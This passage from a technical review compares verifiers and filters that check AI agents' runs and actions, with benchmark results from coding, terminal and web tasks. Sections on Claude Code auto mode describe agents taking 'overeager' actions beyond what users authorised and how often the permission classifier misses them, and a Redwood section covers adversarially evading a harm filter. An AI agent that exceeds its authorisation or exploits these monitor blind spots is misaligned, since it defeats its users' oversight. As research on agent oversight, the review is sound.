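| Coverage | 92.1% | 84.4% |
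| Share of the available gain captured | 38% | 25% |

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so the gain there amounts to about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, selection captured only 18% of the available gain, measured from Claude Opus 4.5's solo score of 76.8%. The selection pipeline of Sunkaraneni and colleagues captured about three-quarters of the available gain on the same benchmark, but it chose among eight runs of one weaker model. The share captured therefore depends on the candidates as well as the verifier.

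The team also tested the method on MedAgentBench, where agents look up guidelines and use tools to work with simulated patient records. Choosing among five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. This is useful because automatic checks for such work take a lot of work to build.

In a further test, with a harness called Terminus-2, selecting among GPT-5.3-Codex runs reached 71.2%. The paper compares this score with single runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not by GPT-5.3-Codex, so the result doesn't show how much selection added.

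### Training a verifier to find the first mistake

A verifier that mostly checks how a run ends will miss many failures. Rahman and colleagues found that the final step looked correct in about 84% of failed coding and terminal runs. Usually, the agent had made an early mistake and continued without fixing it. The best of six frontier models identified the first wrong step in only 27% of failed coding runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

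The team therefore trained a small verifier, Scout, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Scout is based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers prepared 2,416 runs with labels for each step, 1,851 from Terminal-Bench and 565 from coding benchmarks, and trained on 1,904 of them. The labels came without explanations of what was wrong, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an explanation for each step. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels.

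Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. It then judged the runs itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the labels. The design of the reward mattered because about 91% of the steps were correct, so Scout could match most labels by accepting every step. On failed runs, 70% of the reward was the share of correct steps that Scout accepted multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it caught. This product is zero if Scout accepts every step, whereas the average of the two shares would be 0.5. For a verifier that accepts 90% of correct steps and catches half of the incorrect ones, the product is 0.45. The remaining 30% of the reward depended on whether Scout's overall verdict on the run was right.

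For each task, the team selected the run that Scout gave the highest probability of being correct. The candidates came from the LLM-as-a-Verifier developers and included 445 runs on the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks (about five per task) and 1,498 runs on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (about three per task).

| | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-agent score listed | 81.8% | 76.8% |
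| Gemini 3 Flash selects | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro selects | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout selects | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an increase from 75.6%, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, to 78.0%. But the paper also lists 76.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Scout improves on that by 1.2 points, or six tasks.

The Terminal-Bench result looks much stronger but calls for caution, because most of Scout's training runs came from that benchmark. Rahman and colleagues say they removed overlap between the training data and the runs used to test how well Scout finds mistakes, but they don't say this about the runs used for selection. If the training and selection runs share tasks, Scout may have learned what correct solutions to those particular tasks look like. The preprint also still contains placeholders where results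 should be.

A cleaner test used BixBench, a set of biological data-analysis tasks that the team kept out of Scout's training. Selecting among 16 candidates per task raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%. This suggests that some of the skill transfers to new kinds of work, though the gain was only about three points, compared with eight on Terminal-Bench.

### A good selector can be a bad teacher

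Scout used human labels as its training reward, but a verifier can also supply an agent's training reward. Shum and colleagues found two trained verifiers that were almost equally good at selecting among runs but had very different effects when used as rewards. Selecting with Verifier A raised success by 4.7 points, and selecting with Verifier B raised it by 4.5. Training with Verifier A produced steady improvement, while training with Verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

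A and B differed on two other measures. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, was 0.764 for A and 0.669 for B. Calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate, was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

Selection depends only on which run gets the top score, whereas training uses every score. Suppose only the first of four runs is right:

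| | Run 1 (right) | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier's scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference from the group's average | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Another verifier's scores | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Difference from the group's average | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.15 | −0.51 |

Both verifiers select the right run. But if training compares each run with the group's average, as Cursor's method for Composer 2 does, the second verifier rewards two of the wrong runs almost as much as the right one.

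Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to both weak separation and poor calibration, but comparing just two verifiers can't show which mattered more. When training compares runs within a group, an error that raises every score by the same amount cancels out. Weak separation between good and bad runs of the same task therefore seems the more likely cause.

Verifier A is also the better choice for an accept-or-retry filter. A filter needs a fixed score threshold that means roughly the same thing on every task, whereas best-of-n needs only a ranking. In 32 runs on each of eight tasks, Shum and colleagues found that A's scores for successful and failed runs were far enough apart to set such a threshold, while B's overlapped. Two verifiers that look equal in a best-of-n test could therefore have very different false acceptance rates when a product uses them to decide whether to return a result.

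The team's final model, SWE-RM, worked best as a training reward when combined with tests. An agent trained with tests alone reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained with both reached 54.8%. An agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but levelled off below the combination, probably because some of SWE-RM's scores were wrong. On Terminal-Bench, which was not the main training target, agents scored 32.5% with the combined reward, 30.0% with tests alone, and 15.0% with a poorly calibrated verifier.

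How a verifier examines candidates can also affect how useful it is as a reward. Xu and colleagues built R4P, a verifier that reads a description of a software issue and four proposed patches together, then lists the patches it considers correct. It doesn't see the rest of the code, the agent's run or any test results. Seeing the patches together provides some of the missing context, for example by revealing a case that one patch handles and another ignores. Models that judged each patch alone accepted too many wrong ones, and training them with reinforcement learning was unstable, while training on groups went smoothly.

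R4P judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches correctly, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 72.7%, but it more often got all four patches in a group right (41.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for Gemini). Training a simple coding agent with R4P's judgements as the only reward raised the agent's success on SWE-bench Verified from about 16% to 26.2%. Using R4P again to choose among 16 patches raised it to 32.8%. Xu and colleagues did not train a second agent with Gemini's judgements, so their results don't show whether Gemini would have worked as well.

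Running R4P repeatedly would do little to fix its mistakes. In a test with 32 repeats, it gave the same verdict every time on 88.8% of patches. If its overall error rate of 27.8% applies to the patches in this test, it must be consistently wrong about at least one in six of them. Its accuracy was also lower on short patches and on groups of moderately similar patches, where comparison helps least.

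### Choosing among computer-use runs

A verifier can read the whole patch from a coding run, but a desktop run leaves a long series of screenshots in which most of the screen never changes. To choose among runs, Agent S3, the framework from the earlier OSWorld experiments, first reduces each one to a text summary. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes these summaries as accounts of what the agent did and what effect each action had. A judge model then compares the summaries and picks the best run.

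*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports that choosing among ten runs raised success on OSWorld from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 and from 49.8% to 60.2% with GPT-5 Mini. Choosing from a mix of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 runs gave a success rate of 72.6%, about the same as the benchmark's human score of 72.4%.

Most of the difference came from the choice of judge. When WebJudge, another automatic judge, was used to choose among ten runs by GPT-5 Mini, the score was 50.4%, barely better than a single run.

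Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues later measured 78% coverage for the same agent. If coverage with GPT-5 was close to that, selection captured a little under half of the available gain, a larger share than on either software benchmark in the main LLM-as-a-Verifier results.

### Customer service has little direct evidence

Selecting among finished runs is especially difficult in customer service. The customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so a system can't generate several complete conversations and choose one unless it uses a simulated customer, whose responses might differ from the real customer's. Also, no test suite can confirm whether the agent interpreted a complaint fairly or explained a refusal clearly.

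The closest evidence is an additional experiment in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench*. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed several next actions, and the verifier picked one before the agent continued. The average success rate rose from 48.7% with one proposal per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine, so most of the gain came from the first two extra proposals. The result is promising, but it concerns the choice of individual actions and does not show that a verifier can tell whether a finished conversation was handled well. The paper also does not report pass^k for this experiment.

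### Higher average success does not establish a higher pass^k

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* and Rahman and colleagues report the selected run's average success rate, but not how often the whole procedure would succeed when repeated on the same task. With an average of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, the chance that eight repeats on a task would all succeed (pass^8) could be as low as 31%, if every task had the same chance of success, or as high as 86.5%, if the system always solved some tasks and never solved the others. For single runs, which average 83.1%, the range is 23% to 83.1%. These ranges overlap so much that it's impossible to tell from the averages whether selection raised or lowered pass^8.

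A decent verifier can also improve the average a good deal while leaving an agent far from dependable. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and a verifier chooses between two of its runs. When only one run is right, the verifier picks it 78.3% of the time, which is the best accuracy that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached alone. Both runs are right a quarter of the time, and exactly one is right half the time, so the selected run succeeds with probability

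0.25 + 0.5 × 0.783 ≈ 0.64.

This is a gain of 14 points over a single run, but pass^8 rises only from 0.4% to about 3%.

Researchers could measure the effect of selection on pass^k using existing runs. Shum and colleagues collected 32 runs for each task. When they tested smaller pools, they drew them at random five times and reported the mean and variance of the overall success rate, which doesn't show whether the same tasks succeeded each time. Dividing the 32 runs into four groups of eight and selecting one run from each would give four independent results per task. The share of tasks on which all four selected runs succeed would estimate pass^4 after selection.

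## Can an action be checked before it takes effect?

Choosing among finished runs requires giving each run its own copy of everything it can change, and some things can't be copied. If a support agent sends a customer the wrong answer, sampling again only produces a second message. Reversing a payment takes another transaction, which may fail, and restoring a deleted record requires a backup. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mid-Harness* that fresh runs of the same task are also hard to arrange outside benchmarks unless a system can reliably save and restore its full state.

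A system can check each proposed action before the harness executes it. Until then, the action is only text, so the system can sample several proposals and discard most of them without affecting anything.

Checking every action could help a lot, because small risks add up over a run. If a run takes 20 actions and each has a 2% chance of ruining it, the run succeeds 67% of the time, and eight runs in a row all succeed 4% of the time. If a check caught four in five ruinous actions and a sound action replaced each one caught, these figures would rise to 92% and 53%. But the check would have to recognise a bad action without seeing its result.

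### Choosing each action before executing it

Kang and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, tested this with agents that work in a command-line terminal. Their method, Mid-Harness, repeats four steps until the run ends:

1. The system samples several candidate actions, usually eight, from the same history.
2. It drops candidates that are malformed or identical to another one.
3. A verifier receives the task, the history and the remaining candidates, without the agent's reasoning for them, and picks one.
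4. The harness executes that action and adds the result to the history. The system discards the other candidates and samples new ones from the updated history.

The verifier can pick from eight candidates in three ways. It can read the whole list and name the best one, which takes one call. It can score each candidate separately, which takes eight calls. Or it can compare candidates in pairs, using the same ring-and-pivot tournament that *LLM-as-a-Verifier* applied to whole runs. With four pivots, the tournament takes 22 to 25 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair. In each comparison, the verifier writes a short explanation and scores both actions from 1 to 10. Comparisons with a wider gap between the scores count more. A result of 9 against 3 has a weight of 0.67, while a slight preference between two actions that both score 6 has a weight of 0.1.

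The main experiment used TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter agent model, on 98 tasks from the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark. Each configuration ran three times on every task, with eight candidates per action.

| How the system chose each action | pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| First valid candidate of eight | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| TMAX-9B picks from a list | 51.0% | 67.3% |
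| TMAX-9B scores each candidate | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| TMAX-9B compares pairs | 54.8% | 71.4% |
| TMAX-9B, trained as a verifier, compares pairs | 57.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol picks from a list | 68.0% | 80.6% |

The trained verifier is a copy of TMAX-9B that learned to imitate about 117,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. The researchers call this distillation. The original TMAX-9B still proposed the actions, and the copy only judged them.

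Kang and colleagues don't report pass^3, the number of tasks solved in all three runs, but their other figures give a range for it. Without selection, the agent succeeded on 147 of 294 runs and solved 68 tasks at least once, so it solved between 11 and 39 tasks all three times. With GPT-5.6 Sol as verifier, it succeeded on 200 runs and solved 79 tasks at least once. Solving each of those 79 tasks twice would account for only 158 successes, so it must have solved at least 42 tasks all three times. Selection with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore raised pass^3 by between 3 and 49 tasks. With the trained verifier, the range is 20 to 47 tasks, which overlaps with the range without selection, so that verifier's effect on pass^3 is unknown.

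### How much of the gain belongs to the stronger model?

GPT-5.6 Sol never wrote a command, and every action the harness executed came from TMAX-9B. Kang and colleagues conclude from this that the small model must often propose a useful action among its eight candidates, and this seems right.

Some of the skill came from the model choosing the actions, not just the small model proposing them. When each chose from a list of eight in the same way, TMAX-9B gained 1 point over the unaided agent and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18, so replacing the model that chooses accounts for the other 17 points. A typical run has about 20 actions, and a verifier that picks one of eight each time can greatly change the run's course. Similarly, a strong chess player who had to pick every move from a beginner's eight suggestions would still play much better than the beginner.

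A team that pays for GPT-5.6 Sol to read the history before every action could have it do the task itself. Kang and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.6 Sol performs alone, so their experiment can't show whether pairing it with a small model is worthwhile.

The results without GPT-5.6 Sol in the loop are more useful for this purpose, but weaker. When TMAX-9B compared its own candidates in pairs, the gain was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 10.2). The trained verifier's gain was 7.1 points (1.4 to 12.9), but part of that came from what it learned from GPT-5.6 Sol. Training the verifier also brought gains of about 5 points for agents with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, though only the larger agent's interval excluded zero.

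Selection by the untrained agent model also raised TMAX-9B's success rate from 21.7% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 46.7% to 48.0% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The success rate of Nemotron3 Ultra, a much larger model with 550 billion parameters, rose from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On a set of 23 software features, TMAX-9B's success rate rose from 1.4% to 5.8%, but that was only a change from one successful run to four.

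### What the comparisons cost

Over a whole run, TMAX-9B wrote about 600 tokens as a verifier when it picked from a list, 7,000 when it scored candidates separately, and 125,700 when it compared pairs. Much of this work can run in parallel, but the ring has to finish before the pivots can start. Kang and colleagues estimate that pairwise comparison adds the time needed to write 26,600 tokens in sequence, compared with at most 1,300 for the other two methods. At 100 tokens a second, that would add about four and a half minutes. The median task took about seven minutes without selection.

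When the verifier answered each comparison with only a letter and no explanation, the total output of the agent and verifier fell by 63%. The estimated price of a run fell only from 17.4 cents to 13.8 cents, because the verifier still has to read the task and history for every pair. The shorter answers did no visible harm with TMAX-9B, whose success rate was 56.1%, but they lowered the success rates of the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter agents. Asking the trained verifier for five answers per pair instead of one made the results worse, at 53.4%.

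Checking actions used fewer tokens than running whole tasks repeatedly. The trained verifier reached 57.1% in a single run. Choosing among five finished runs, with TMAX-9B as the judge, also reached 57.1% but used about three times as many tokens. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Choosing among three finished runs gave 55.1%, which rose to 66.3% when the trained verifier had also selected the actions within each run.

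Testing a new action verifier also takes many new agent runs. Researchers can test a new judge of finished runs on runs they already have, but when a verifier chooses a different action, the next screen, the candidate actions and the outcome all change. Kang and colleagues therefore had to run the agent 294 times for each configuration.

### What the verifier still gets wrong

Kang and colleagues compared the TMAX-9B verifier's choices with GPT-5.6 Sol's on 21 tasks held out of training. Training raised the share of steps on which both ranked the same candidate first from 39% to 58%. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four steps of a run to 54% in steps 17 to 32. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the disagreements and marked 1,810 of the trained verifier's judgements as clear mistakes. In two-thirds of these, the verifier misjudged what a command would do or whether it could run.

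In one case, the agent needed to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate would kill every process whose command contained "9090" and then start the server. Its own command contained "9090", so it could kill itself before the server started. The trained verifier's output described the process search as broad, but the verifier still scored this candidate 7 and the safer one 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored them 2 and 9.

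These counts depend on one model's assessment of another, because there is no known correct answer for each step. Agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't guarantee that an action was right.

Mid-Harness has a more basic limit for irreversible actions, because it always executes one of its candidates. If all eight would delete the wrong folder, the verifier can only choose among them, so preventing the damage requires a check that can reject every candidate. The experiments also took place in disposable environments and measured whether tasks succeeded, not how much damage the agent did along the way.

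### Deciding when to stop a run

A check that can block an action needs a threshold, and setting one is harder when the check runs at every step. Suppose it wrongly flags a good run 5% of the time at each step. If its mistakes at different steps were independent, 20 checks would flag 64% of good runs at least once.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to control this total. The method takes scores from any verifier and decides after each step whether to stop the run. It scores an action only after the harness has executed it and returned the result, so it can't prevent a mistake in that action, only later ones.

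Even when scores are accurate, stopping low-scoring runs can prevent many successes. In an example from the paper, 99% of runs receive a score of 0.005 and 1% receive 0.5, and each score is exactly the run's chance of success. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-scoring group is so large.

E-valuator instead asks how much more common a sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones. It estimates this ratio from past runs whose outcomes are known. At each step, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) predicts the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If π is the overall success rate, the ratio is

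M = ((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π)).

For example, suppose 60% of runs succeed, and the scores after three steps imply a 20% chance of success. Then M is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so this sequence of scores is six times as common among failed runs as among successful ones.

If the ratios were exact, the threshold could come from Ville's inequality, which implies that M has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α in a successful run, however long the run is. Stopping each run when M reaches 20 would therefore stop at most 5% of successful runs. Because the ratios are only estimates, E-valuator instead sets its threshold using a second set of past successful runs. It records the highest M that each run reached and picks a threshold that nearly all of them stayed below. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the method will stop at most a share α of future successful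 runs.

A strict limit on false alarms requires many examples. The second set must contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, or the method never stops anything. Sadhuka and colleagues assign 90% of the total allowance to α and 10% to δ. With that split, a false alarm rate of 10% requires 49 successful runs, and a rate of 1% requires 765.

The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble the past ones, so a new model, harness or mix of tasks would require a new set of runs. It covers only false alarms, so a verifier with meaningless scores would also satisfy it, but would catch few failures. Users who care more about misses can swap the roles of the successful and failed runs to limit the share of failed runs that go unstopped, but the guarantee then no longer limits false alarms.

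Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On HotpotQA, where an agent searches for facts, they set a lenient limit of 40% on false alarms.

| HotpotQA, limit of 40% | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Threshold from past runs, without the ratio | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

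E-valuator stayed under the limit on all six datasets and caught the most failures, or tied for the most, among the methods that did so. The token savings were modest. On the MATH benchmark, it kept 86% of the agent's accuracy with 84% of the tokens, while skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The best result in the paper was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

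None of these tasks involved changing records or sending messages. The procedure accepts any sequence of scores, so in principle a verifier could instead score each action before the agent takes it, though Sadhuka and colleagues did not test this.

### Filters on code suggestions

Code completion is the simplest deployed case, because a suggestion does nothing until the programmer accepts it. A filter decides whether to show each suggestion. In a false alarm, the filter hides a suggestion the programmer would have accepted, and in a miss, it shows one the programmer doesn't want.

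de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, describe two such filters at JetBrains, which makes programming editors. One, the trigger, decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. The other decides whether to show it. Both are small models that use signals such as typing speed, and the second also uses features of the suggestion itself. JetBrains had reason to try them, since its users accepted only 31% of the suggestions they saw.

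In A/B tests, the company compared users with and without the second filter:

| Change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that users accepted | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Share that users actively dismissed | −36.7% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −35.0% (n.s.) |
| Share of all code that came from suggestions | −9.6% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) |

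Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant. The groups were small, with 62 to 151 users each.

The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that users were better off, because a filter can raise it simply by showing fewer suggestions. If accepted suggestions stayed the same length, the Java figures imply that users saw nearly 40% fewer suggestions for the same amount of typing. Users also took less code from suggestions in all three languages. The drop wasn't significant in any single language, but the filter probably hid some suggestions that people wanted. By comparison, Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions without an apparent loss of accepted ones. Part of the JetBrains result came from fixed rules, such as hiding code that doesn't compile.

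The trigger was tested on more users, with about 1,750 Kotlin users in each group, all of whom also had the other filter. Acceptance rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%, which this time was statistically significant. The trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that blocking a request changes what the programmer does next, which can lead to new requests.

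They also report that an earlier filter by Mozannar and colleagues, who were affiliated with GitHub, could hide 25% of generated suggestions, 95% of which programmers would have rejected. If programmers would have accepted 27.5% of all suggestions, the rate for GitHub's Copilot in 2022, the filter would hide 4.5% of the suggestions they wanted and raise the acceptance rate to 35%.

Filters that perform well on recorded data can fall short in use. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) tested four such filters with 34 developers over two weeks. Three lowered the acceptance rate compared with using no filter, and the best raised it by only 1%.

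### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent that runs the wrong command can destroy work, whereas an unwanted code suggestion only wastes a moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Its auto mode uses a classifier to make most of these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks only some of an agent's actions. The agent may read and search files without a check because doing so changes nothing, and it may edit files inside the project because the user can review the edits in version control. A classifier, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, which are harder to undo.

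The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action more carefully. The system blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

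| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overeager ones, along with about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would then be false alarms, and an agent that took 100 checked actions would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. This is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

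In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

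### Is the classifier better than the person it replaces?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often human testers and a classifier stopped dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

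The people refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%. Their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the test probably understates people's ability to catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where losing a file would not have mattered to them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak when permission is ambiguous.

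Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. The same caution applies to the finding that teams using auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

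A stress test gave much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 prompts based on four jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Opus, with human checks, judged whether the user had authorised each of the agent's 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones.

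Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false alarm rate was 31.9%. Together, the figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions the system had exempted from checking, such as edits to project files. These edits are usually easy to undo, unless the file controls a live service.

More than half of the actions in the stress test were unauthorised, so its prompts were far harder than everyday work. Its miss rate and Anthropic's 17% come from different situations, and neither applies to every user. A team whose requests are often vague should expect a miss rate above 17%.

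### Trying the command out first

Both the classifier and the Mid-Harness verifier have to predict what a command will do from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files it can affect, and then gives the approver a short report of what changed.

The paper describes two commands that auto mode had allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. In one case, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. With the reports, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent found a safe way to finish each job. The reports raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command that the approver allowed.

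Testing a command in a sandbox first again requires a copy of the environment, but only for one command at a time. This works for files and databases, but a sandbox can't show whether a customer will misunderstand an email or whether a payment is going to the wrong person.

Kang and colleagues recommend keeping human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study suggests that such checks will help little if people have to approve every command. But people seem to look more carefully at bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

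## Is human feedback better spent on training the agent or on training a filter?

When a Claude Code user rejects a plan, the rejection by itself stops only that plan. A developer who records the rejection can also use it to train the agent to propose fewer such plans, to train a verifier that screens later plans, or to help decide which past runs the agent should imitate. Because people's time is expensive, the developer needs to know which use improves the agent most.

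### Early comparisons

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared two of these uses at OpenAI. The agent, built on GPT-3, answered questions with a text-only web browser. It read a summary of the current page and issued commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage, then wrote an answer supported by its quotations. The agent first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of these comparisons.

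The team then used the same reward model in two ways: to train one version of the agent with reinforcement learning, and to pick the best of 64 attempts at each question by an unchanged version. Compared with the imitating agent's answers, people preferred the reinforcement-trained agent's 58% of the time and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Selection therefore improved the answers more than twice as much on the Bradley-Terry scale (0.75 versus 0.32). Using both methods was little better than using selection alone.

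Selection had an obvious advantage because it used 64 attempts per question, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning used one. Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons. The web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts visit many more pages, so the reward model can evaluate more of what was found afterwards. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the imitating agent, with and without selection, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its errors more easily than selection did. Reinforcement learning also made the agent's attempts less varied, so there were fewer distinct answers to select from.

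The experiment provides little evidence about agents whose actions change things. WebGPT could only search and read, so the 63 discarded attempts did no harm. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent would answer the same question well every time, because it measured which answers people preferred on average.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind used human ratings in more ways in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Their system, GopherCite, sent each question to Google Search, and a 280-billion-parameter model wrote an answer with a word-for-word quotation from one of the results. Raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and picked the better of two answers. The team trained the model to imitate answers that raters judged good. They also trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs and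 used it for reinforcement learning, for choosing among answers and for deciding when to refuse.

| Answers that raters found plausible and supported | Factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (facts) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

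Reinforcement learning added about 10 points when the model gave one answer per question. Selection without reinforcement learning added 30 points on factual questions and 21 on explanations. Combining the two did worse than selection alone on factual questions and better on explanations, but each test had only about 120 questions and the margins of error overlap. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of answers, and note that it had also involved more training on requests for explanations.

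The system used the reward model as a filter, replying "I don't know" if even the best answer scored below a threshold. Refusing about 30% of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest from 80% to 90% for factual questions, and from 67% to 80% for explanations. Out of 100 factual questions, the system would give roughly 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 without refusals. It therefore gives up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better for explanations, where it gives up 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones. Whether refusing is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

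The filter could select only for qualities the raters had judged. GopherCite was no more truthful than the model it started from on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. GopherCite also wrote its answer in one step after a single search, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long-running agent could use a score to decide when to give up.

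### A filter for rare failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used all their human labels to train a filter. A language model added one sentence to fan-fiction stories, and the filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Contractors labelled the roughly 166,000 story excerpts used to train the filter.

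The final version of the filter, a small classifier, blocked any sentence it scored above 0.18%, where 100% meant certainly injurious. In a test on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, it missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained an injury and blocked 24.5% of the harmless ones. Filtering reduced the share of excerpts containing an injury from about one in 41 to about one in 37,000. It had almost no effect on quality, since people preferred the filtered text 49.4% of the time, against the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

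The test found only two misses, so the true miss rate could be three times the measured one. A test of 100,000 labelled examples was too small to measure the rate precisely, or to distinguish a classifier that missed two injuries from one that missed three.

The team also paid contractors to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss, then added these examples to its training data. The average time contractors took to find another miss then roughly doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with a tool that suggested word changes and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. But the extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts, where the original classifier had missed only two injuries. A team would therefore need labels for deliberately difficult cases mainly if it expected people to try to fool the filter.

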